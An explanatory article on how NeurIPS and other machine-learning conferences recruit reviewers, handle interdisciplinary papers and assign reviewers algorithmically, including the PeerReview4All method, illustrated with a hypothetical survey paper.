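# Peer review at machine-learning conferences: how it selects papers, and whether reviewers' backgrounds matter

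## How a paper moves from submission to decision

In peer review, researchers judge one another's work before publication. In machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data, most peer review happens at a few large annual conferences. The best known are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Authors submit complete papers by a deadline, volunteer reviewers score them, and a hierarchy of chairs decides which to accept.

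Machine learning, like the rest of computer science, treats conference papers as its main publications, whereas in most sciences a conference talk previews a journal article. This is usually explained by speed. A conference has a deadline and a decision date, which were just over twenty weeks apart at NeurIPS 2026. Journals can be quick too, but they don't gather an audience on a given day. When NeurIPS (2026) announced its 2026 journal track, it noted that journals accept papers on a rolling schedule and offered their authors a place at the conference for "increased visibility". The track has 88 papers: 64 from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 16 from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and 8 from the *Annals of Statistics*.

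An acceptance also serves as a credential. Employers, grant panels and promotion committees often lack the time or training to read a candidate's papers, so they rely on the name of a well-known conference on the CV instead. People in the field assume this more than they measure it, but institutes do count their papers. The Munich Center for Machine Learning, MCML (2026), advertised 110 papers at NeurIPS 2026, 16 of them in workshops, and the Montreal institute Mila (2026) announced more than 90 at the main conference. NeurIPS also runs a careers site around the meeting, open this season from September 1 to January 12.

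NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025 and accepted 5,290 of them (24.52%), according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Submissions had more than doubled since 2020, when there were 9,467. The program chairs, the few people in charge of a year's reviewing, called the acceptance rate on par with earlier years. They also wrote that they had accepted comfortably fewer papers than the venue could hold, so lack of space explains very few of the roughly 16,000 rejections. ICML is now similar in size, with over 24,000 papers in its 2026 round, according to Dudík's *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026).

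### Reviewers' backgrounds

Here, a reviewer's background means the discipline and methods they trained in, not their seniority or reviewing experience. "Outside work" means submissions that take their central methods or standards of evidence from a discipline other than machine learning. Does the decision on such a paper depend on whether its reviewers trained in that discipline? If so, does the conference mainly reject sound papers or mainly accept unsound ones?

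A paper might forecast AI progress by asking several thousand AI researchers by what year they expect machines to manage certain tasks, then combining the replies into a probability for each year. Such a paper has no new model or algorithm, no proof and no benchmark result (a score on a standard test), which are what reviewers of mainstream machine learning are used to weighing. Its worth depends on who answered and who did not, how far the wording of the questions affected the answers, and how hundreds of conflicting estimates were merged. A survey methodologist checks these things by habit, but a specialist in computer vision may never have had a reason to.

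The 2025 program chairs acknowledged that people with backgrounds from statistical physics to psychology were joining the field, and that existing reviewers "may not be topically qualified" to handle the new subjects. They did not estimate how often this happened.

### From May to September

To submit this imagined survey paper to NeurIPS in 2026, its authors would first have had to choose a track, a division of the conference with its own call, criteria and chairs. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* lists AI for the social sciences and the socio-technical aspects of AI among the main track's topics, and welcomes interdisciplinary papers that do not fit existing categories, so the survey appears to qualify. There were also tracks for evaluations and datasets and for position papers, which argue for a view and which NeurIPS (2026) required to be substantially written by humans. Authors cannot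 change tracks later or submit the paper to two at once, so a wrong choice means waiting a year to try again. Within the main track they also pick a contribution type, which affects how reviewers read the criteria. The survey would probably go under "General", the catch-all.

For NeurIPS 2026, abstracts were due on May 4 and full papers on May 6. The main-track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) allows nine pages of content, plus references, appendices and a checklist on responsible research. Data and code can go in a separate file. Reviewers do not have to read supplementary material. This matters more for a paper that reports a survey than for many others, because an outsider can hardly judge the sampling without the details.

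Some papers are desk-rejected at this point, meaning they are rejected without full review. The grounds are mostly formal, such as too many pages, the wrong template, a breach of anonymity, or the same work being under review elsewhere. The organisers also warn in the call for papers that irrelevant papers risk desk rejection from every track, so somebody has to judge relevance before any specialist has read the paper.

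Review at NeurIPS is double-blind, meaning that reviewers and authors do not learn each other's identities. However, authors may post a preprint under their names while the paper is under review. Reviewers must not look for it, but one who has already come across it can still review the paper. Anonymity may also be weaker for a survey of AI researchers, since some of its reviewers may have received the questionnaire.

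Reviewers and chairs then state which papers they would like to handle, and the organisers use these preferences and other information to assign papers. Reviewers read and score each paper. An area chair (AC) oversees the reviewers, chases late reviews, leads the discussion and recommends acceptance or rejection. In 2025 the main track had 1,663 ACs, or one for about every 13 papers. A senior area chair (SAC) supervises around ten ACs and checks that they apply a similar standard, and the program chairs make the final decisions. For 2026 NeurIPS tried to give each AC papers from a single subject area, and to group SACs with ACs in the same area.

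A reviewer who feels unqualified for a paper should tell the AC right away, and the organisers expect to reassign some papers in the first week. Reviewers who keep the paper fill in a form in which they summarise the work, describe its strengths and weaknesses, ask the authors questions, and rate quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). They also give the paper an overall score and rate how certain they are. The scales, in condensed form, are as follows.

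| Score | Overall verdict | Reviewer's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Strong accept: flawless and groundbreaking | (scale stops at 5) |
| 5 | Accept: solid, of high potential value to at least one sub-area of AI or of wider moderate impact | Certain; knows the related work well and checked the details |
| 4 | Borderline accept: solid, with more for it than against it | Confident, though a misunderstanding is possible |
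| 3 | Borderline reject: solid, with more against it than for it | Fairly confident; did not check details carefully |
| 2 | Reject: for example technical flaws or weak evaluation | Quite likely to have missed central parts |
| 1 | Strong reject: for example results already well known | An educated guess; outside the reviewer's area, or hard to understand |

The full definitions of the overall score repeatedly use the word "evaluation", which in machine learning usually means experiments where the right answers are known. A forecast for 2040 can't be checked yet, so a reviewer of the survey paper has to work out alone what a good evaluation would be.

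Reviewers can also flag papers for ethical concerns, including those about research on human subjects. NeurIPS expects authors who work directly with human participants to follow their institution's procedures for such research. Ethics reviewers comment on flagged papers, but only the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, and only in extreme cases.

Before the authors see the reviews, the area chair (AC) writes an initial meta-review, a short summary of where the paper stands. It should either warn that the objections look too serious to answer, set out the questions that will decide whether the paper is accepted, or, for relatively few papers, indicate that acceptance is almost certain. NeurIPS asks ACs to know the papers themselves and to focus more on the reviewers' comments than on their scores.

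The authors were due to receive the reviews and the initial meta-review on July 22, eleven weeks after submission. A technical fault forced the organisers to take everything down and release it again, according to a July 23 notice on the conference home page (NeurIPS, *2026 Conference*). Authors then had from July 27 to August 3 to post a rebuttal, their reply to the reviews, and to discuss the points with reviewers and the AC. The handbook caps each reply at 10,000 characters, though NeurIPS (2026) told authors in its July newsletter that they could exceed this by posting several comments. Authors may report new results but cannot revise the paper or attach files. The survey's authors could, for instance, break down the answers by respondents' seniority to address a concern about bias, but they could not send a redrawn figure.

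From August 3 to August 10, the reviewers and the area chair continued the discussion without the authors being able to see it. The discussion that authors see before then can mislead them. The 2025 program chairs noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end a back-and-forth, then kept silent or criticised the paper in private.

The AC then revises the meta-review, explains the recommendation and discusses it with the SAC, who takes the harder cases to the program chairs. An AC may overrule reviewers who all agree, but NeurIPS wants a justification as thorough as a full review and suggests that the AC consider seeking an extra review. This matters for outside work such as the survey paper. If all its reviewers misjudge it in the same way, its acceptance depends on one AC noticing the mistake and finding time to write the equivalent of a review while handling a dozen other papers.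 Some rejections are unrelated to the paper itself. In 2025 the program chairs reversed 11 decisions because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer.

Authors learned the outcome on September 24. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers without the reviewers' names. It does the same for rejected papers only if their authors ask within two weeks and reveal their own names. Anyone using public NeurIPS reviews to study how outside work fares will therefore see reviews for all the accepted papers but only for the rejected papers whose authors chose to release them.

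### Hostile, unqualified, or the wrong venue

If a reviewer gives the survey paper a 2 because they find little novelty, want a comparison with existing methods and think the whole paper rests on opinion, its authors will probably feel wronged. Whether the review is unfair depends on where it came from, which the authors may not be able to tell from the text alone.

A hostile reviewer may be competent to judge a paper but unwilling to judge it fairly, for example because of rivalry or contempt for surveys. NeurIPS asks area chairs to counter the biases they perceive. Its organisers write in the handbook that "Unfashionable subjects should be treated fairly but often aren't", but they give no data to support this.

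A well-meaning but unqualified reviewer may ask for a comparison with existing methods, because good machine-learning papers contain one, and overlook a survey's response rate, because nobody taught them to look for it. The confidence score is a limited safeguard, since it relies on reviewers to recognise gaps in their own training. Someone who has never studied survey methods can sincerely report a confidence of 4. A confidence of 1 is not much clearer, because it covers both papers outside the reviewer's area and papers that were hard to understand, possibly because they were badly written. NeurIPS advises area chairs to judge the quality of the review instead, because the score may reflect personality, but an area chair needs to know something about surveys to recognise a poor review of one.

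A paper may also be rejected because it does not fit the venue. A fair-minded reviewer with a doctorate in survey research might admire a paper's questionnaire and still vote to reject, because the advance is in questionnaire design and would be more useful to readers of a journal on that subject. A better reviewer would not help these authors, who need a different venue or should have chosen a different track when they submitted in May.

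One way to tell why a paper was rejected is to ask whether a different reviewer would have accepted it. If a fair reviewer with the same training would have, the cause was hostility. If only a reviewer trained in surveys would have, the cause was the original reviewer's background. If neither would have, the paper was either unsound or submitted to the wrong venue. No author can run this test on a single submission, and the causes can overlap, since a reviewer can be both ignorant of a method and contemptuous of it.

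Authors' complaints are also a poor guide because authors have no reason to complain when a reviewer approves their flawed paper. A reviewer who cannot spot a biased sample may just as easily approve a bad survey with an impressive number of respondents, and its authors may not know that anything went wrong.

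## Who the reviewers are and how they are recruited

A conference's reviewer pool is everyone it can assign to judge papers in a given year, so a survey methodologist can review a survey only if the conference has recruited one. In 2014 NeurIPS, then called NIPS, had 1,474 active reviewers and 92 area chairs (Lawrence, *A Retrospective on the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*). By 2025 the main track had 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs and 199 senior area chairs. The table adds some of the years between, and its most recent figures come from NeurIPS's published fact sheets and reports.

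| Year | Submissions | Reviewers | Area chairs | Submissions per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,678 | 1,474 | 92 | 1.1 |
| 2016 | 2,425 | 3,242 | 100 | 0.7 |
| 2019 | 6,743 | over 4,500 | not given | about 1.5 |
| 2023 | 12,343 | 12,974 | 968 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 15,671 | 13,640 | 1,393 | 1.1 |
| 2025 | 21,575 | 20,518 | 1,663 | 1.1 |

From 2014 to 2025 the number of reviewers grew about fourteenfold and the number of submissions about thirteenfold, so NeurIPS still has roughly one reviewer per paper. If it is short of anything, it is experience, or training in the subjects of its newer papers. (For 2025 as a whole, NeurIPS gives higher totals of 21,921 reviewers and 1,985 area chairs, probably because they cover every track.)

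The conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) has an even larger pool. Its 2026 program committee had 28,000 members, three times as many as the year before, for nearly 29,000 submissions, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). Computational linguistics conferences have had more trouble keeping up with submissions. Many of them share a reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review, where submissions rose by 62% between the January and May rounds of 2026. The number of reviewers rose by only 23%, and the number of qualified area chairs hardly changed, according to *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (ACL Rolling Review, 2026).

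### Invitation

Chairs traditionally invite people they know, people their colleagues recommend and past reviewers. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) describes how this worked when chairs still chose most reviewers personally. The conference's board and recent area chairs nominated about 350 candidates for area chair. The board voted on them, and the program chairs then chose 100. Each area chair suggested at least 30 reviewers, preferably with doctorates. Of the 2,500 people suggested, 1,100 accepted. The organisers asked each of them to "clone themselves" by inviting someone with a similar research background and at least equal qualifications, which added another 500 reviewers.

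Cloning is a sensible way to find more reviewers for subjects the conference already covers, but it cannot find reviewers for new subjects. If no area chair had thought of a survey methodologist, cloning would not have found one.

In 2020 ICML used formal criteria to invite 68% of its 3,012 regular reviewers, according to *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020). To be invited, a person needed several years of publishing and reviewing at leading machine-learning venues, an above-average record as a reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, or a recommendation from a meta-reviewer, ICML's equivalent of an area chair. Someone from another discipline could realistically qualify only through a recommendation, and would have to know a meta-reviewer to get one.

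A conference may invite only a minority of its authors to serve as reviewers or in other roles. In 2019, NeurIPS invited about a quarter of its 15,920 authors, and slightly over 70% of those invited agreed.

Area chairs can also invite an outsider to review a single paper. In 2019 more than 40% did so, sending close to 400 invitations, and almost 80% of those invited accepted. The 2026 handbook still allows external reviewers, as long as the chair or reviewer who wants help formally invites them through the conference's software. This route suits the survey paper best, because the area chair can choose someone who knows the method. However, the 300 or so people who accepted in 2019 could have reviewed at most about 5% of submissions, and an area chair must first notice that a paper needs an outside reviewer.

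### Self-nomination

ICML issued a public call for reviewers in 2020 and accepted volunteers who had at least two papers at top machine-learning venues and had already reviewed for one. These volunteers made up the other 32% of its regular pool. NeurIPS followed in 2025 with five criteria, listed in *Self-nomination for reviewing at NeurIPS 2025* (Pascanu, Chen and colleagues). The table applies these criteria to a survey methodologist who has never published or reviewed in machine learning.

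| Criterion for reviewers | Would the survey methodologist meet it? |
|---|---|
| A PhD in a relevant field | Depends on what counts as relevant |
| At least two first-author papers at listed venues in the past five years | No |
| At least ten citations to first-author papers in relevant fields | Depends on what counts as relevant |
| Reviewed for a listed venue at least twice in a row | No |
| Author of at least four peer-reviewed papers on relevant topics, workshops included | Depends on what counts as relevant |

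The 21 listed venues were conferences and journals in machine learning and neighbouring fields such as computer vision, language processing and data mining, including two conferences on health. The list had no journals of economics, psychology or survey research. It also left out the *Annals of Statistics*, even though that journal contributes to NeurIPS's journal track.

Applicants did not have to meet every criterion, and people with other backgrounds could explain in a text box why they were ready to review. The survey methodologist therefore had a chance of being invited, depending on what the chairs considered relevant. The chairs also warned that they might invite only a random subset of eligible applicants, which would give no preference to specialists in subjects the pool lacked.

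Candidates for area chair faced stricter criteria and had to meet some of the following: five papers as last author (usually the senior researcher on a project) in the past five years, ten papers in their area of expertise, two consecutive terms as area chair, or five as reviewer. Only papers and terms at a shorter list of ten conferences counted, such as NeurIPS, ICML and the main computer-vision meetings. The methodologist would meet none of these criteria. Area chairs can overrule reviewers, so outside knowledge could correct the most mistakes in this role, but its criteria are the narrowest.

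ICLR 2026 had a form on which people could nominate themselves or others. It covered the nominee's position, affiliation, number of papers at ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, and when they had last reviewed for these conferences. It had no question about discipline, though a chair could have looked this up through the links to nominees' web pages and publications.

### Compulsory reviewing

Conferences increasingly require authors to review, since their submissions create the need for reviews. In 2020, NeurIPS for the first time required all authors to agree to review if asked (Synced, 2020). For its 2026 conference, AAAI expected every author to join the reviewer pool unless extenuating circumstances prevented it, and then vetted them on their research experience. ICML required authors to nominate a qualified "reciprocal reviewer" for each 2026 paper, and authors with four or more papers had to review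 or take on another role.

ICLR's rules for 2027 require authors with three or more papers to review at least six, unless they are serving as chairs. Every submission must also have an author who is registered to review at least three papers and has published at least once at one of 25 venues in machine learning, language, vision, robotics or general AI. If a paper has a qualified author but nobody registers, ICLR rejects it without review, although the program chairs can make exceptions. A paper without any qualified author is exempt, but each person may co-author only one such paper. ICLR also limits each author to 20 submissions and rejects any excess at random.

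ICLR's organisers said that about 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author on the program committee. They rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers. Many clearly contained low-quality or AI-generated work, though others were excellent. The organisers acknowledged that the new limits could constrain "established interdisciplinary researchers that have published outside the reciprocal reviewing list". The limit of 20 affects few people, since fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded it the year before.

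If three sociologists wrote the survey paper with an established machine-learning researcher, the researcher could satisfy the rule by reviewing three papers, and the sociologists would not have to review anything. If the sociologists wrote it on their own and none of them had ever published at a listed venue, the paper would be exempt and none of them would review. In both cases ICLR would receive a survey paper without gaining a survey specialist to review it. This kind of compulsory reviewing adds reviewers who resemble the field's established authors.

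It has not relieved the pressure either. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) report in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* that ICLR 2027 had 40,458 papers under review by early November 2026, more than twice as many as the previous year. They argue that caps and compulsory reviewing affect how many papers arrive and who reads them, but not how chairs turn the reviews into decisions.

### Students and first-time reviewers

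The 2016 conference has the best data on reviewers' seniority, because its organisers counted reviewers by career stage. Besides inviting reviewers directly, they asked each paper's authors to name at least one volunteer, and then invited all the volunteers.

| NIPS 2016 | Senior researchers and faculty | Junior researchers and postdocs | PhD students | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited reviewers | 1,236 | 566 | 255 | 12% |
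| Volunteer reviewers | 143 | 206 | 827 | 70% |
| Both groups | 1,379 | 772 | 1,082 | 33% |

So a third of the pool were students even then. Verma writes that early-career researchers do much of today's reviewing, but gives no figures. The NeurIPS program chairs said they had to recruit more area chairs through self-nomination in 2025, and so had more first-time ones, but did not say how many.

The growth of the reviewer pool implies a minimum number of newcomers. NeurIPS had 13,640 main-track reviewers in 2024. Even if all of them returned in 2025, another 6,878 people, a third of that year's reviewers, had not reviewed for the main track the year before. By the same calculation, at least 16% of area chairs had not served the year before. At AAAI, where the committee tripled, at least two-thirds of the 2026 members had not been on the previous committee. These shares are higher if many of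 the previous year's reviewers dropped out. Some of the newcomers had presumably reviewed in earlier years or at other venues, so not all were beginners.

Volunteer reviewers in 2016, many of them students, marked papers much as invited reviewers did. Shah and colleagues compared the marks out of five that the two groups gave for quality, novelty, impact and clarity. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found a significant difference only for clarity, which volunteers marked slightly more harshly. The gap was about 0.08 standard deviations, too small to notice in any single review. Invited reviewers were clearly more confident, by 0.29 standard deviations, and participated slightly more in the discussions.

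The study also found no significant difference in how often reviewers within each group disagreed, but this result is much weaker. Shah and colleagues measured disagreement by checking whether two reviewers who had judged the same two papers ranked them in the same order. For the volunteers they had only 37 to 49 such comparisons on each criterion, too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

Students and professors gave similar average scores in the study, which eases the worry that students mark more harshly. The study did not examine the text of the reviews and had no independent measure of which papers deserved acceptance, so the two groups could still have made very different mistakes. It also did not divide reviewers by discipline. A student and a professor who both trained in machine learning might give a paper based on a survey the same score and overlook the same flaw in its sample.

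Conferences can also judge potential reviewers by a trial review, rather than by career stage or publications. For their ICML experiment, Stelmakh and colleagues asked students and recent graduates, mostly from five American universities, to review one unpublished paper each. They received 134 reviews and recruited the people who wrote the best 52. Only 12% of these recruits met ICML's requirements for self-nomination, so the usual filters would have excluded most of them. People from other fields, such as survey methodologists, could take the same kind of test, but the candidates in this experiment all worked in fields related to machine learning.

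### Does the pool reproduce itself?

When a conference requires reviewers to have published at machine-learning venues, past reviewers' decisions determine who can review next. If those reviewers tend to reject outside work, fewer people who do that work qualify. The reviewer pool then stays much the same, so later surveys go to reviewers much like the earlier ones.

Even if reviewers are perfectly fair, a survey could end up without a reviewer competent to judge it. Survey methodologists mostly publish in their own journals, so a pool of people with machine-learning publications will contain few of them. The stronger claim, that the rules keep outsiders out year after year, is true only if reviewers also reject outside work more often than equally good mainstream work, and the recruitment rules are not enough to establish that they do.

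In 2019 NeurIPS accepted only about 10% of papers by authors who had neither been invited to serve nor written a paper with anyone who had, compared with 21.6% of papers overall. Reviewers had shown just as much interest in these papers beforehand, so the low rate does not seem to reflect unappealing topics. Established researchers favouring work like their own could explain these results and ICLR's from 2026, but so could newcomers writing weaker papers. Neither conference distinguished between authors from other disciplines and beginners in machine learning.

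The criteria differ in how strictly they limit reviewing to people who have already published at these venues. ICLR's reciprocal reviewers need only one paper, but it must be at a listed venue. NeurIPS's criteria allow someone with no such paper to be a reviewer but not an area chair. The volunteer scheme of 2016 was probably the most open, since people could join by submitting a paper and Shah and colleagues mention no publication requirement.

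The reviewer pool may be more varied than the criteria suggest, because the venue lists screen people by where they have published, not by what they trained in. A sociologist who was the fifth of eight authors on a paper about image datasets would qualify as a reviewer for ICLR 2027, and would be fully competent to judge surveys. A physicist or psychologist who moved into machine learning after a doctorate may have a publication list just like a computer scientist's. How much more varied the pool is depends on how common such careers are, and on whether people keep up with the methods of a field they left years ago.

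There is also a reasonable argument for requiring reviewers to have published in the field. ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* argues that every scientific community has its own norms, and that if the pool is too diverse, authors might be frustrated to have their papers judged by another community's standards. The organisers had nevertheless relaxed a requirement of three papers at their main venues after complaints that it was too strict, and they consider other candidates individually when a paper has no qualified reviewer.

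This is a good reason not to assign a paper on a new language model to a survey methodologist, who might ask for a sampling plan that the paper does not need. The argument is weak for a paper that reports survey results, because its methods come from the "other community". A conference could recruit such reviewers for a limited range of papers. NeurIPS does something similar in its position paper track, for which it sought area chairs "from a diverse range of disciplines" in 2026.

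### What is known about reviewers' disciplines

The reviewer statistics that these conferences publish do not give the share who are survey methodologists, economists or psychologists. NeurIPS's accounts of 2016, 2019 and 2025 contain no breakdown by degree or department, and neither does AAAI's account of how it assigned papers in 2026. Organisers may hold such data, or have published it somewhere less prominent. NeurIPS's 2019 program chairs reported that about 70% of reviewers and area chairs came from academia, but that figure covers all departments.

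Declared subject areas come closer to showing reviewers' backgrounds. At the 2015 conference, 78 reviewers named reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and reward, as their main subject. Shah and colleagues found that 50 of them belonged to a cluster of reviewers who shared few papers with the rest of the pool. Data like these can reveal an isolated group, but they don't show which discipline a reviewer comes from, since reinforcement learning is a topic within machine learning that an economist and a computer scientist could both choose.

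*Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) again grouped submissions by topic and found that most were in machine learning or computer vision. Papers in larger areas had slightly better matches with their reviewers than papers in smaller ones, which Cui and colleagues attributed to a denser supply of suitable reviewers.

In 2020, ICLR instead asked reviewers to rate how well they knew a paper's area on a four-level scale, from not knowing much about it to having published in it for several years (Rieck, *A short analysis of ICLR 2020 reviews*). Even an honest answer would not show whether a reviewer understood the paper's methods. For example, someone who had spent years building models to predict AI progress could choose the top level for a survey of experts' predictions without having studied sampling.

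NeurIPS's 2025 program chairs doubted that the existing reviewer pool was qualified to review some newer subjects. They also wrote that "even experienced reviewers may struggle to cover some topics" while expert communities were still emerging. Because they ran the process, the chairs were in a good position to notice such problems, but they offered the point only as one reason why reviewing had become noisier.

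A conference can lack expert reviewers for two reasons. When a topic is new, there may be hardly any experts to recruit, and the conference can only wait for them to appear. Survey research, by contrast, is an old discipline with plenty of experts. Most of them publish elsewhere, but NeurIPS could invite them to review.

NeurIPS might not need many reviewers trained in survey research. If, for illustration, 1% of the 2025 pool had that training, that would be about 205 people. If NeurIPS assigned four reviewers to each paper at random, a survey would have only about a 4% chance of getting at least one of them. If NeurIPS could identify them and each reviewed five papers, they could give about 500 surveys two reviews each. But the organisers' records may not show who they are. The 2026 NeurIPS handbook told people they need not list publications unrelated to the conference's topics in their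 profiles, so a former survey researcher might appear there only as the author of machine-learning papers.

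## How papers are matched to reviewers

Recruiting a survey methodologist helps a survey paper only if the conference assigns the paper to that reviewer. In 2025 the NeurIPS main track had about 443 million possible pairs of papers and reviewers, far too many for people to compare. Software has done most of the matching for a decade. In 2016 it chose five of each NeurIPS paper's six reviewers, according to *PeerReview4All* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2018).

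The software first gives every pair of reviewer and paper a similarity, a number meant to predict how well the reviewer would review the paper. It then assigns reviewers to papers so that the similarities are as high overall as the conference's rules allow.

### Affinity scores, bids and subject areas

The similarity usually starts from an affinity score, which a program computes by comparing the text of a submission with the reviewer's past papers. An older program, the Toronto Paper Matching System (TPMS), compares their words, giving more weight to words that are frequent in a document but rare across all documents. "The" therefore counts for almost nothing, while "questionnaire" counts for a lot. Two documents that share many rare words get a high score.

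Newer programs use a neural network to turn each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure how close two embeddings are. One of them, SPECTER, was trained on citations, so papers linked by citations tend to have embeddings that are close together. It is available on OpenReview, the website NeurIPS and ICLR use for reviewing. A variant, SPECTER+MFR, gives each paper several embeddings for different facets of it.

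A second input is reviewers' bids, which are their stated preferences for papers. Some conferences add a third, subject areas that authors and reviewers choose from a list. Conferences have no agreed way to combine the three, and Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues (2023), in *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem*, found no evidence showing which way is best.

In 2024, NeurIPS matched papers to reviewers using only affinity scores and bids, which it added together (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2024, on the conference's blog). Reviewers could bid at five levels from "Very Low" to "Very High", and a missing bid counted as neutral. A "Very High" bid was enough to match a reviewer with a paper even when their affinity score was zero.

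### The assignment problem

Suppose a conference has n reviewers and m papers. Let sᵢⱼ be the similarity between reviewer i and paper j, usually a number from 0 to 1. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if reviewer i gets paper j, and 0 if not. Each paper needs λ reviewers, and no reviewer may get more than μ papers. The standard method chooses the values of xᵢⱼ that make the total similarity as large as possible:

maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

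The sums run over all reviewers and all papers, and the choice has to respect three constraints.

| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = λ for every paper j | Every paper gets exactly λ reviewers |
| Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ μ for every reviewer i | Nobody gets more than μ papers |
| xᵢⱼ = 0 if i has a conflict of interest with j | Nobody reviews a paper by someone close to them |

The reviewers must have enough capacity between them, so nμ must be at least mλ. In 2025, four reviews per paper would have come to 86,300 reviews, or about 4.2 per reviewer. Linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a sum under limits like these, solves the problem efficiently, and NeurIPS relied on it for years.

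Conflict-of-interest rules probably exclude a larger share of the qualified reviewers for a paper in a small specialism than for other papers. At NeurIPS, two people have a conflict if they have shared an institution or co-authored a research article in the past three years, if one supervised the other's doctorate, or if they are family or close friends. If only five people in the pool can judge a survey and two of them have conflicts with its authors, only three can review it. Losing two reviewers would matter much less for a paper on language models, which many more people can judge.

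A small example shows how maximising the total can affect such a paper. Three reviewers each take one paper, and three papers each need one reviewer. Papers A and B are on mainstream machine learning, and paper F is on forecasting.

| Paper | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (mainstream) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| B (mainstream) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| F (forecasting) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The largest possible total is 1.8, which comes from assigning R1 to A (0.9), R2 to B (0.8) and R3 to F (0.1). R1 is the only reviewer with any real similarity to F, but assigning R1 to A produces a higher total, so F goes to a reviewer who knows almost nothing about its topic.

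Alternatively, the conference could make the worst match as good as possible. F then gets R1 (0.5), A gets R2 (0.4) and B gets R3 (0.7). The total falls to 1.6, but no paper has a match below 0.4. Most of the loss falls on paper A, whose match drops from 0.9 to 0.4, now the lowest of the three. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a review at 0.1 is than one at 0.4, which the similarities don't measure.

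### Protecting the worst-off paper

Stelmakh, Shah and Singh designed an algorithm, also called PeerReview4All, for the second goal. It adds up the similarities of each paper's reviewers and tries to make the lowest of these sums as high as possible:

maximise minⱼ Σᵢ sᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. It remains NP-hard even if each paper needs only two reviewers and similarities can take only three values. PeerReview4All is therefore designed to find a good approximation.

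It starts with no permitted pairs and adds them one at a time, from highest similarity to lowest. After each addition, it checks whether the permitted pairs are enough to give every paper a reviewer without overloading anyone. In the example, the first five pairs are A–R1 (0.9), B–R1 and B–R2 (both 0.8), B–R3 (0.7) and F–R1 (0.5). These are not enough, because R1 is the only permitted reviewer for both A and F. The sixth pair, A–R2 (0.4), frees R1 for F, and the search stops with the second assignment above.

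When each paper needs λ reviewers, the algorithm runs this search λ times. It first looks for one good reviewer per paper and fills the remaining places afterwards, then does the same starting with two good reviewers per paper, and so on up to λ. It keeps whichever result is best for the worst-off paper, fixes that paper's reviewers, and repeats the process for the remaining papers. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh proved that the worst-off paper always gets at least 1/λ of the best achievable sum, or a quarter with four reviewers per paper. With one reviewer per paper, the result is optimal.

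One simulation of PeerReview4All closely resembles the situation that outside work faces. It has 80 conventional papers, 20 non-mainstream papers and 100 reviewers, with four reviewers per paper and four papers per reviewer. Eighty of the reviewers are experts, with a similarity of 0.9 to conventional papers and 0.5 to non-mainstream ones. The other 20 are weak reviewers, whose similarities are 0.5 and 0.15. Maximising total similarity assigns all the weak reviewers to the non-mainstream papers and gives a total of 300. PeerReview4All assigns experts to those papers instead, which lowers the total only to 296. The non-mainstream papers' average similarity rises from 0.15 to 0.5, but weak reviewers now write a quarter of the reviews of conventional papers.

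To estimate how this affects decisions, Stelmakh, Shah and Singh treated a reviewer's score as the paper's true quality plus random error with variance 1 − s, where s is the similarity between reviewer and paper. The average of four scores then has a standard deviation of 0.46 if all four reviewers have a similarity of 0.15, 0.35 if they have 0.5, and 0.16 if they have 0.9. In four of their five simulated scenarios, including this one, PeerReview4All led to fewer wrong acceptances than maximising total similarity did.

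In this model, poorly matched reviewers add random error, which causes some good papers to be rejected and some bad ones to be accepted. But the model leaves out bias and assumes that reviewers' errors are independent. Four reviewers with the same gap in their training may all miss the same flaw, and averaging their scores will not correct for it.

The table compares the two approaches on data from real conferences. Kobren and colleagues ran the tests for MIDL, a medical-imaging conference, and CVPR, a large computer-vision one. For ICLR 2018, Stelmakh, Shah and Singh used similarities reconstructed from public records, with the conference's authors in place of its reviewers. The first figure in each cell is for maximising the total, and the second is for PeerReview4All. The scales differ between conferences, so only figures within a row are comparable.

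| Conference | Papers | Worst-off paper's sum | Average sum | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDL | 118 | 0.90 / 0.92 | 1.71 / 1.67 | 0.1 seconds / 5 minutes |
| ICLR 2018 | 911 | 0.12 / 0.15 | 0.413 / 0.406 | not given |
| CVPR 2017 | 2,623 | 0 / 0.77 | 2.08 / 1.96 | 47 seconds / 54 minutes |
| CVPR 2018 | 5,062 | 1.37 / 12.68 | 22.23 / 21.48 | 4 minutes / 2.4 hours |

At CVPR 2017, maximising total similarity would have left at least one paper with three reviewers who all had zero similarity to it. Avoiding this lowered the average similarity by about 6% and took an hour of computing, which is not much for something a conference does once a year. At ICLR, PeerReview4All came within 2% of the best possible result, yet the worst-off paper still had little more than a third of the average similarity. A better algorithm can only share out more evenly the suitable reviewers who are already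 in the pool.

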